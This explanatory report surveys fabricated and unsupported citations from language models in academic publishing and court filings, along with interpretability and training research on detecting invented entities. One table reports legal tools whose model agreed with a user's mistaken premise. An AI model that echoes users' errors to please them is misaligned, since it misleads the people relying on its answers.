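In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. They lose the right to submit for a year, and afterwards a peer-reviewed venue must accept each paper before arXiv will take it. The reason, as quoted by 404 Media, is that if authors didn't check such output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

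The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to nonexistent papers or a chatbot's comments left in the text. An automated flag falls well short of that standard when most flags are false alarms, so a person has to confirm each case. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports doubts about whether arXiv can do this at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in submissions had been passing its moderation.

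An author who cites real papers without reading them runs less risk under this rule. A reference that exists but does not support the claim it is cited for is weak evidence of unchecked machine output, since people also make this mistake.

### Search tools that cite only what they retrieved

Researchers can avoid most invented references by using an academic search tool instead of a chatbot. Tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit retrieve papers from a scholarly index and have a language model summarize them. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes a typical design in which the system gives each retrieved paper a tag, such as R1, and the model writes only the tag after a claim. Ordinary code then checks that every tag belongs to a retrieved paper and replaces it with the full reference. If a tag fails the check, the model rewrites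 the answer.

The model never writes a title or an author's name in the reference, so it cannot invent one there. It may cite only the papers that the search has just returned, so the list of allowed papers changes with every question.

In 2026, Tay ran 50 references from Consensus and 50 from Undermind through an existence checker. The checker matched 93 with confidence, although 14 of those had small errors, mostly in the year or the journal. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, two from Consensus and five from Undermind. Tay looked up all seven by hand and found they were real. Some lacked a DOI, and one was missing the word "Cite" from "Cite Unseen" in its title.

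None of the 100 references was fabricated, which agrees with two studies from 2024 that Tay cites. A sample of this size cannot rule out a fabrication rate of up to about 3%, but that is far below the rates for chatbots working from memory. The test did not check whether the papers supported the claims they were cited for. Tay warns that the tag check can't establish this, because the model may put R1 after a claim it took from R2, or cite the right paper but overstate its findings.

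Searching the open web may offer less protection. Xu and colleagues turned on web search for the 13 models they tested and found no consistent effect on how often the models invented references. They used a third-party service that may not have activated each model's full search system, so this is weak evidence about the companies' own products.

### How a support check works

Research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with links, provide a larger test of which citation problems remain when the sources exist. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked the links in the models' reports.

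A program splits each report into sentences and pairs each sentence with the links that follow it. It then fetches each linked page and runs three tests. The first checks whether the page loads. In the second, a language model judges whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence. In the third, a language model looks in the page for the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The sentence fails if the page contradicts them, doesn't mention them or leaves them uncertain.

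The table shows the results for the 11 proprietary models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
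| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly every link worked, but the share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from 39% to 77%. If GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 sentences with citations, the cited page would fail to support about 523 of them. Checking for dead links would catch none of these, and checking whether the page is on the right subject would catch at most 63. The other 460 or more would cite a working page on the right subject that does not support the sentence.

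A correct statement fails if the page it cites doesn't contain it, so these percentages don't measure how often the reports are true. The method may also overcount failures. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link of its own, including any the agent added from general knowledge. The judge is a language model, which the researchers adjusted after reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgments.

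Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy in an earlier benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit and colleagues, 2026) found 40% to 80%. Even at 94%, about one citation in 17 lacks support. The tests differ in their questions, systems and rules for pairing claims with links, so the citation accuracy of any one product is uncertain.

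More searching made the problem worse. Pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's sentences with a limit of two tool calls, but only 16.7% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. At least 92% of the pages were relevant at every setting. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up which source contains which claim as the material accumulates. The rule for pairing sentences with links could also contribute, if longer searches lead to longer passages with fewer links.

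A page that supports a claim can still be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that no current benchmark checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### Which error is harder to find

A tool restricted to real sources can still cite them for claims they don't support, and these errors take the most work to detect. The system built by Shi and colleagues takes about 11 seconds to check whether ten references exist. To check whether ten papers support ten claims, a person has to read at least part of each paper. Zhao and colleagues describe these unsupported citations as more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

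An invented reference can also be a sign of problems in the rest of a paper. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues found that 69 of more than 3,200 papers, mostly on AI in education, had at least one reference they could not verify. They argue that if authors made mistakes in their references, which are among the easiest parts of a paper to check, other parts deserve a closer look. arXiv's penalty is based on the same reasoning.

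Suppose an author pastes in 40 references that an AI tool suggested and reads none of them. If the tool is a chatbot, a few may be made up, and an editor who finds one has a reason to distrust the manuscript. If the tool cites only papers it retrieved, all 40 pass the database check, and the editor gets no sign from it that the author was just as careless.

Checking that a reference exists and checking that it supports the claim differ less in effort than they seem to. A lookup quickly confirms that a real paper exists, but a failed lookup doesn't prove that a paper was invented. Sixteen assistants spent a month checking 2,530 flagged references, and most of that time went to real works that the databases had missed. Checking support is also becoming easier now that a language model can do the first reading.

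A real source also lets the reader discover the error. A link from one of the research agents usually leads to a page on the right topic, where the reader can see that the number is different or missing. If the cited paper is invented, a reader who looks for it learns only that the reference is bad, and still doesn't know whether the claim is true. Automated support checks also need a real source, because they have to fetch its text.

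This advantage depends on someone opening the source, and often nobody does. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 13 of 75 researchers who use AI tools said they cited papers the tools suggested without reading them. A real source that doesn't support the claim is clearly a better error than an invented one for a reader who opens it, but a worse one for an editor who screens hundreds of papers only by checking that their references exist.

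People were careless with references long before chatbots. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. The rest probably copy the reference from another paper.

The publisher Elsevier made up a paper, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two coauthors, to show authors how to format a reference. *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes how a Dutch statistician noticed it in a journal's guidelines and tried to find the paper because the first author's name resembled a former colleague's. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reports that more than 500 publications had cited it by then. None of the citing authors can have read the paper, though some may have left the sample reference in their manuscripts by accident.

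The 20% estimate is about whether people read the papers they cite, and someone who copies a reference without reading the paper may still cite it for something it says. Onweller and colleagues did not run their support check on reports written by people, so their results can't show whether research agents misuse sources more often than human authors do. A fair comparison would run the same program on human-written literature reviews, with the same judge and the same rule for pairing sentences with sources.

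### How invented papers enter the indexes

An existence check is reliable only if the index lists only real works, and Google Scholar can list invented ones. When it finds a reference that it can't match to any document, it may create an entry from the reference alone and label it "CITATION". Such entries are useful for books that exist only in print, but an invented paper can also get one, which then collects citations like any other entry.

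Tay looked into one invented paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing articles are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have made the original mistake. However, the articles come from poor sources and their dates may be wrong. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and gave as evidence a web page from another journal, which had cited the same invented paper.

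Errors in real titles spread in the same way. Xu and colleagues found that 16 conference papers cited the paper on a method called AugMix under the wrong title. Google Scholar counted 220 citations of that version. The researchers traced the mistake to the "cite" button on the website OpenReview, which supplied the wrong title. A check that looks for other papers citing the same title would wrongly confirm it.

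Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. In the last step of their own check, they accept a reference if Google Scholar consistently shows several papers citing the same title. An invented paper therefore drops out of their count once enough authors have copied it, just as a registry lookup stops flagging an invented package name after an attacker registers it. The measured rate could fall while the number of papers citing invented work continued to rise.

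Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which supply data to many academic search tools, appear not to create entries from unmatched references. But if their matching is too loose, they can attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. This credits the real paper with a citation it didn't receive and sends readers to the wrong source.

An index could stay closer to a verified list by requiring the document itself, or a publisher's registration of it, before creating an entry. This rule would leave out some real works that exist only in print, and it would still admit a fake paper that someone has uploaded in full, including one written entirely by a language model.

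## Court filings and legal research tools

In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to check citations, whereas an editor may never open the works a paper cites. The opposing side found false citations this way in Leiske v. Kidd, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate cases.

### A correction that kept the false statements

On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a brief revised with generative AI. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, Rollo filed a corrected version and admitted that he had not verified the citations in the original.

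In a July 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will writes that the correction removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but left the statements in place. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002, for the principle that fiduciaries, such as company directors, "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". *Perconti* concerns the use of a company's money for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

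Removing the quotation marks made the errors harder to find. A reader can disprove a quotation by searching the decision for its words, but has to read the decision to disprove a paraphrase. In a letter a day after the correction, Rollo insisted that his cited authorities were real and supported his arguments. Perconti is a real case, so a check for invented cases would have passed it before and after the correction.

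*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Will fined Rollo $2,500 in November but spared his firm. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, which he used to help draft and condense the arguments. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself.

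According to the legal data company Vaquill, the court in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a 2025 Oregon case, found that deleting invented cases while keeping the statements of law was not a correction, and called it a coverup. Software that deletes every citation it cannot find would do the same thing automatically, leaving the claim without a source.

### Research tools that search real cases

Instead of general chatbots, lawyers can use research tools that search a closed collection of legal documents. Like the academic search tools, these use a language model to write an answer from the documents they retrieve, with links to the sources. The largest sellers are LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".

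Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims in spring 2024. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only guidance written by the company's own lawyers. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 were about differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't pick ones they already knew the tools got wrong.

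Legal experts graded every answer by hand for whether it was correct and whether its sources supported it. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. A correct answer that cites Obergefell v. Hodges, which established the right, is grounded. The same answer citing Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning, is "misgrounded", because that case does not support it. An answer that cites nothing is ungrounded.

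Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and correct answers without sources count as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% |

Ask Practical Law AI seems about as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the last column, but mainly because it often failed to give a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, 44% of Westlaw's and 47% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single false statement was enough to count against an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

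These rates combine wrong answers with right answers that cite the wrong source, and they don't separate invented law from misused real law. Magesh and colleagues describe 20 errors from the three products in detail, and 19 of them misstate or misapply real law. In the other, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the ratio doesn't estimate how common each kind of error is overall.

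### What the vendors were promising

Much of the disagreement between vendors and researchers is about what "hallucination" means. When LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI in 2024, it said it was not promising perfection, only that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations. If that means only that each link leads to a real document, the promise doesn't cover whether the answer is correct. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could keep such a promise by linking to Brown v. Board of Education in response to every question.

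Even the narrower promise may not have held. The study cites a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI cited cases supposedly decided in 2025.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the researchers had published their first results. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they made the questions difficult on purpose, so the rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. The products have also changed since 2024, so the figures are not a reliable measure of current versions.

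Court records from 2026 show that lawyers still run into trouble with legal research tools. In United States v. Farris, decided in April, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court warned that buying a tool from a reputable legal technology company does not remove the risk of errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes an October case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. We can't tell from these cases how often the tools make mistakes, because nobody counts the answers that cause no trouble.

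### How a search through real cases goes wrong

The search can pick the wrong document because it relies partly on similar wording. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI used a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding term with an unrelated meaning.

The search also returns results when no correct document exists. Researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered Luther v. Locke, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther. The correct answer was that no such judge existed. The collection contained only real cases, but the tool still attributed one of them to an invented person.

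Even when the search finds a relevant case, the model can misread it. Court opinions describe what each side argued before they give the ruling, and a passage taken out of context may not make clear who is speaking. Westlaw's tool reported that United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock had recognized a federal statute as unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, and the court rejected the argument. In another answer, the tool wrote that a court had recognized users' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life. The cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

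A legal research tool can describe a real ruling accurately but miss that it has been overruled. Lexis+ AI described the California decision Arturo D. as though it still applied. That decision had allowed police to search a car for identity documents without a warrant. The tool cited People v. Lopez, the decision that overruled Arturo D., as its source.

Checking whether the cited case was still valid would not have caught that mistake, because People v. Lopez itself had not been overruled. The same problem appears in an answer about abortion law. Lexis+ AI relied on a standard from Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, but cited a later case that described the standard, and LexisNexis's own symbol marked that case as good law.

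Westlaw flags cases that are no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues noticed that its tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. One such rule, about when a court can decide certain legal issues, came from a Missouri decision that the state's Supreme Court had overruled, and that decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. The researchers suspect that the system wrote the answer first and then suppressed citations to flagged cases. If so, the filter removed the best clue that the statement was wrong but left the statement in place, much as the corrected briefs did in Leiske and Couvrette.

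The next table shows what contributed to each product's hallucinated answers. An answer can have more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court or overruled, for example) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

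These are the researchers' best explanations, since they could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages the model received. If these explanations are right, a better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's search often found relevant documents, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. Removing nonexistent cases from the collection would have prevented neither kind of error.

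### When the right ruling is not among the options

Demir tested how newer models respond when the right ruling is missing. The test uses 5,314 questions from CaseHOLD, a larger dataset built from US court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a few words in parentheses that state what the cited case decided, known as its holding. In each question, those words are removed and the model must choose the right holding from five real ones.

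In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Demir also added a sixth option to every question, saying that none of the holdings was right. For five of the ten models, the table shows both errors with that option, choosing it when one of the holdings was right and not choosing it when none was. Jev, the last model in the table, is a "decision model", which gives each option a probability instead of writing text.

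| Model | Right holding missing: chose a wrong one | Right holding present: answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Every holding the models chose came from a real case, so none of their errors was a fabrication. Jev made the fewest wrong choices when the right holding was missing, but it also rejected about a quarter of the right holdings.

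The six models that generate text could output only the letter of an option, and they ran with little or no reasoning. Demir did not test them without this restriction, so the results don't show whether it made them less likely to answer "none", as it did for some small models choosing between tools. More reasoning might also have changed the results.

Demir found that a second model can catch some of the wrong choices. In one setup, the system accepted Gemini's answer only if another decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, chose the same option. Otherwise, it sent the question to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while correct answers barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%. However, unnecessary reviews, in which a question went to a person although the right holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. At those rates, the second model is worth using if a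 wrong citation is at least 10% worse than an unnecessary review. In legal work it is usually far worse, because a wrong citation can lead to sanctions, while a review takes a little of a lawyer's time.

### Invented and misrepresented cases in court

The best-known record of such errors is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was only alleged. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford explains that it distinguishes fabricated cases from false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases and reliance on overturned cases.

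The database grew from an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,203 by October 19, 2026. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts 11 US entries from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from the first seven months of 2026.

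Of the 2,203 matters, Demir counts 933 (42%) in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. One filing can contain several kinds of error, so some of the 933 may also involve invented cases, and some of the other 58% may involve none.

| Case | Date | Invented cases | False quotations | Misrepresented cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | June 2023 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
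| Flowz Digital v. Dalal | May 2025 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Coomer v. Lindell | July 2025 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Matter of Matos | November 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Riverchase v. Goldwyn | January 2026 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Mata v. Avianca became famous because two New York lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin also records seven misrepresentations in that case, so misrepresentation has been a problem from the start. For Matter of Matos, Charlotin lists only misrepresented cases, and the lawyer received a public censure. The Riverchase entry also includes one overturned case, which Charlotin lists separately as outdated advice.

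The published totals don't show whether the mix of hallucination types has changed. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type up to mid-December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents were also frequent. Demir's count from October 2026 covers the whole database rather than only the new entries. Testing for a trend would require counting each type by year, which the database's downloadable file makes possible.

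Citation errors don't seem to fall steadily with newer models either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were bad, compared with 1.23% for versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures include cases that don't exist and names that don't match their citations, but not real cases that fail to support a claim. If a newer model invents fewer cases, misrepresented real cases may make up a larger share of its errors even if they are no more frequent than before.

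Some errors fall between the two categories. One model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that volume and page number belong to Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., so a lookup by number would find a real case. Liu and colleagues count the citation as hallucinated because the name and number don't match.

### What courts are likely to miss

The database records only errors that someone noticed and a court discussed. It probably undercounts real cases that were misrepresented, because they take more work to find than invented ones and are easier to mistake for ordinary bad lawyering.

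An order by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania shows how much an opponent can overlook. The court found eight instances in which a motion by IBSpot.com cited authorities that did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were quoted inaccurately. It then waited for the other side's response, which flagged only one quotation that did not appear in the cited opinion.

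Software could help courts find such errors, but it still raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some false holdings written by language models, and gave GPT-5 access to legal search tools. It caught 84.4% of the bad citations overall and 83.2% of the misrepresented rulings. Its F1 score was only 55.0%, which implies that more than half of the citations it flagged were sound. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free legal databases often lack page numbers. People without a lawyer, who account for most US entries in Charlotin's database, are the least likely to have access to paid legal databases.

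The database also rarely shows which tool caused an error. Vaquill examined 587 US entries involving lawyers and found that only 117 named a tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers.

Even a named tool may not be the source of a particular mistake. Charlotin's entry for Flowz Digital v. Dalal names Lexis+ AI and records an invented case, which LexisNexis's promise about linked citations was supposed to rule out. But the entry alone doesn't prove that the tool produced that citation or linked it to a document. The entry for Coomer v. Lindell lists seven tools, including ChatGPT and Westlaw's AI. Because so few entries identify a tool, the database cannot show whether lawyers who use retrieval tools cite fewer invented cases than those who use chatbots, or whether they misrepresent more real ones.

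## What the model itself registers about names it does not know

Court records show what a model wrote, but not whether anything inside the model differed between naming a real case and making one up. If there is a difference, researchers could use it to measure more directly the tendency to fabricate, and developers could try to train models to act on that difference.

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers look for meaningful patterns in these numbers. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into thousands of simpler patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once.

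### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that depend on whether a model can recall facts about a name. They tested Gemma 2, an open Google model, on basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model correctly gave at least two facts about it, such as a movie's director, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

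They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and kept the features that separated the two for all four types of entity. The best "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" feature to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect answers by steering, which adds a large amount of a feature to the activations while the model runs. Steering with the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, while the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but made up an answer when the researchers turned up the "known" feature.

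The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Later parts of the model collect facts from the last token of a name, and steering with this feature made them draw less on that token, even for famous names.

The researchers found the features in the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. Steering with the same features changed the chatbot's refusals, so chat training seems to have linked refusals to a signal that already existed.

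### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers. They tested the model with Michael Batkin, a name it has no information about. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". When asked in the chat format which sport he plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of him.

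The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format activates, so the model declines by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

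This mechanism can fail if a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous.

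The researchers had to use interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and some failed. Turning up the unknown-name features, for example, did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Whether models rely on these features

A feature that changes a model's answers when turned up very high may have little effect at its usual level. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma experiment and confirmed that strong steering works, raising abstention on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the "unknown" feature near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error.

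They also paired 148 questions about known entities with similar ones about unknown entities. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the value of the "unknown" feature from each question about an unknown entity into its paired question about a known entity reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying the "known" feature reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly distinguishable from zero.

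This weakens the claim that one or two features control abstention, but familiarity may still affect it. Che and Li also tested a broader pattern, the average difference between activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this pattern into questions about known entities reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. Removing it from questions about unknown entities eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, copying it reproduced 27% of the difference and removing it eliminated 61%.

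### Detecting an unknown name without declining

A model can also carry a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still make up an answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. A simple classifier perfectly separated the two groups using the model's activations. But steering the model with the average difference between the groups' activations made it fabricate more.

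Names like "Norlandia" may look invented, which would make the task easier, but the activations also separated common real entities from obscure ones almost perfectly. The researchers got better control by mixing the detection pattern with one that produces refusals. The model then refused 60% of questions about plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora", up from 13%, and only one of 55 questions about real things.

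*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found the same gap in a larger set of models, using 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. Activations distinguished real from invented names in all four model families, but only one of the twelve models, Gemma 4 12B, declined to answer without intervention. Qwen3 14B kept answering confidently, although it was right only 16% of the time even about the most popular tenth of the entities.

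Steering Gemma 4 towards unfamiliarity raised refusals on well-known entities from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards familiarity lowered refusals on unknown entities from 73% to 0%. Brzezinka distinguishes familiarity from the policy that uses it to decide when to abstain. If that is right, training could reduce fabrication by changing the policy, without teaching the model any new facts.

### A probe that flags names as the model writes them

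Developers can also use the signal without changing the policy. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model generates long answers.

The researchers first had models write long answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labeled it as supported or not. Each token in an entity received that entity's label. The simplest probe multiplies each activation in one late layer by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity.

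Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. Training therefore shifts gradually from scoring every token to scoring only the highest-rated token in each entity.

The next table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the chance that a method rates an error above a correct item, so guessing scores 0.5. The first column gives the best result from three methods that measure the model's uncertainty, such as checking whether several answers to the same question agree in meaning. The last column gives the result for a probe trained together with small changes to the model's weights.

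| Test | Best uncertainty method | Simple probe | Probe with weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The training data did not include the medical and mathematical questions, so the probes' advantage extends to new topics. Probes also worked on text written by other models, with AUC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

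These scores are still too low for unsupervised use. On long factual answers, the best probe caught 72% of unsupported entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. If a text contained 1,000 entities and 100 were unsupported, the probe would catch 72 of those and wrongly flag 90 others. The labels are also noisy. In a test with planted errors, the labeling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

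Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer and replacing it with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of questions in a factual test and got fewer than 30% of those right. Using the probe improved accuracy on attempted questions, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

The simple probe also filters output without changing the model's weights. Unlike a list of allowed names, it can replace a doubtful answer with an abstention without needing a record of which names exist.

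### False relations between real names

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors assert a false relation between real entities. For example, Karpathy and the ImageNet paper are both real, but Haiku's answer falsely claims that he wrote it.

An allowed list of researchers and papers would contain both names, so it would let the wrong answer through. A probe trained to detect invented names could also miss the error, because the title is real and appears often in training text. Familiarity helped cause this error, and the title may produce the same signs of familiarity in a wrong answer as in a right one.

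The probes can catch some of these errors. The labeling system sometimes marked a whole phrase as unsupported when no single name in it was wrong, and the results on mathematics suggest that the probes pick up a more general sign of error. But a probe's score for finding invented entities doesn't measure how well it finds false relations.

A list could block the error about Karpathy if it recorded who wrote each paper instead of only names and titles. This approach works for relations that a database already stores. But nobody has a complete list of the claims that each court ruling or research paper supports, so errors like those in the legal filings would remain.

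### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

Changing the tendency to fabricate requires changing the weights. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They collected web pages for each training question, and a second model checked each answer against those pages. An answer earned 1 point if nothing in it contradicted the pages and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also earned 1 point.

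They tested Qwen3 8B, an open model, on PopQA and GPQA before and after this training. PopQA has short questions about entities, many of them obscure, and GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions. They instructed the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
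| GPQA, before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Wrong answers on PopQA fell by 44 percentage points, while correct ones fell by about 2. The tradeoff was worse on GPQA, where wrong answers fell by 22 points and correct ones by about 5.

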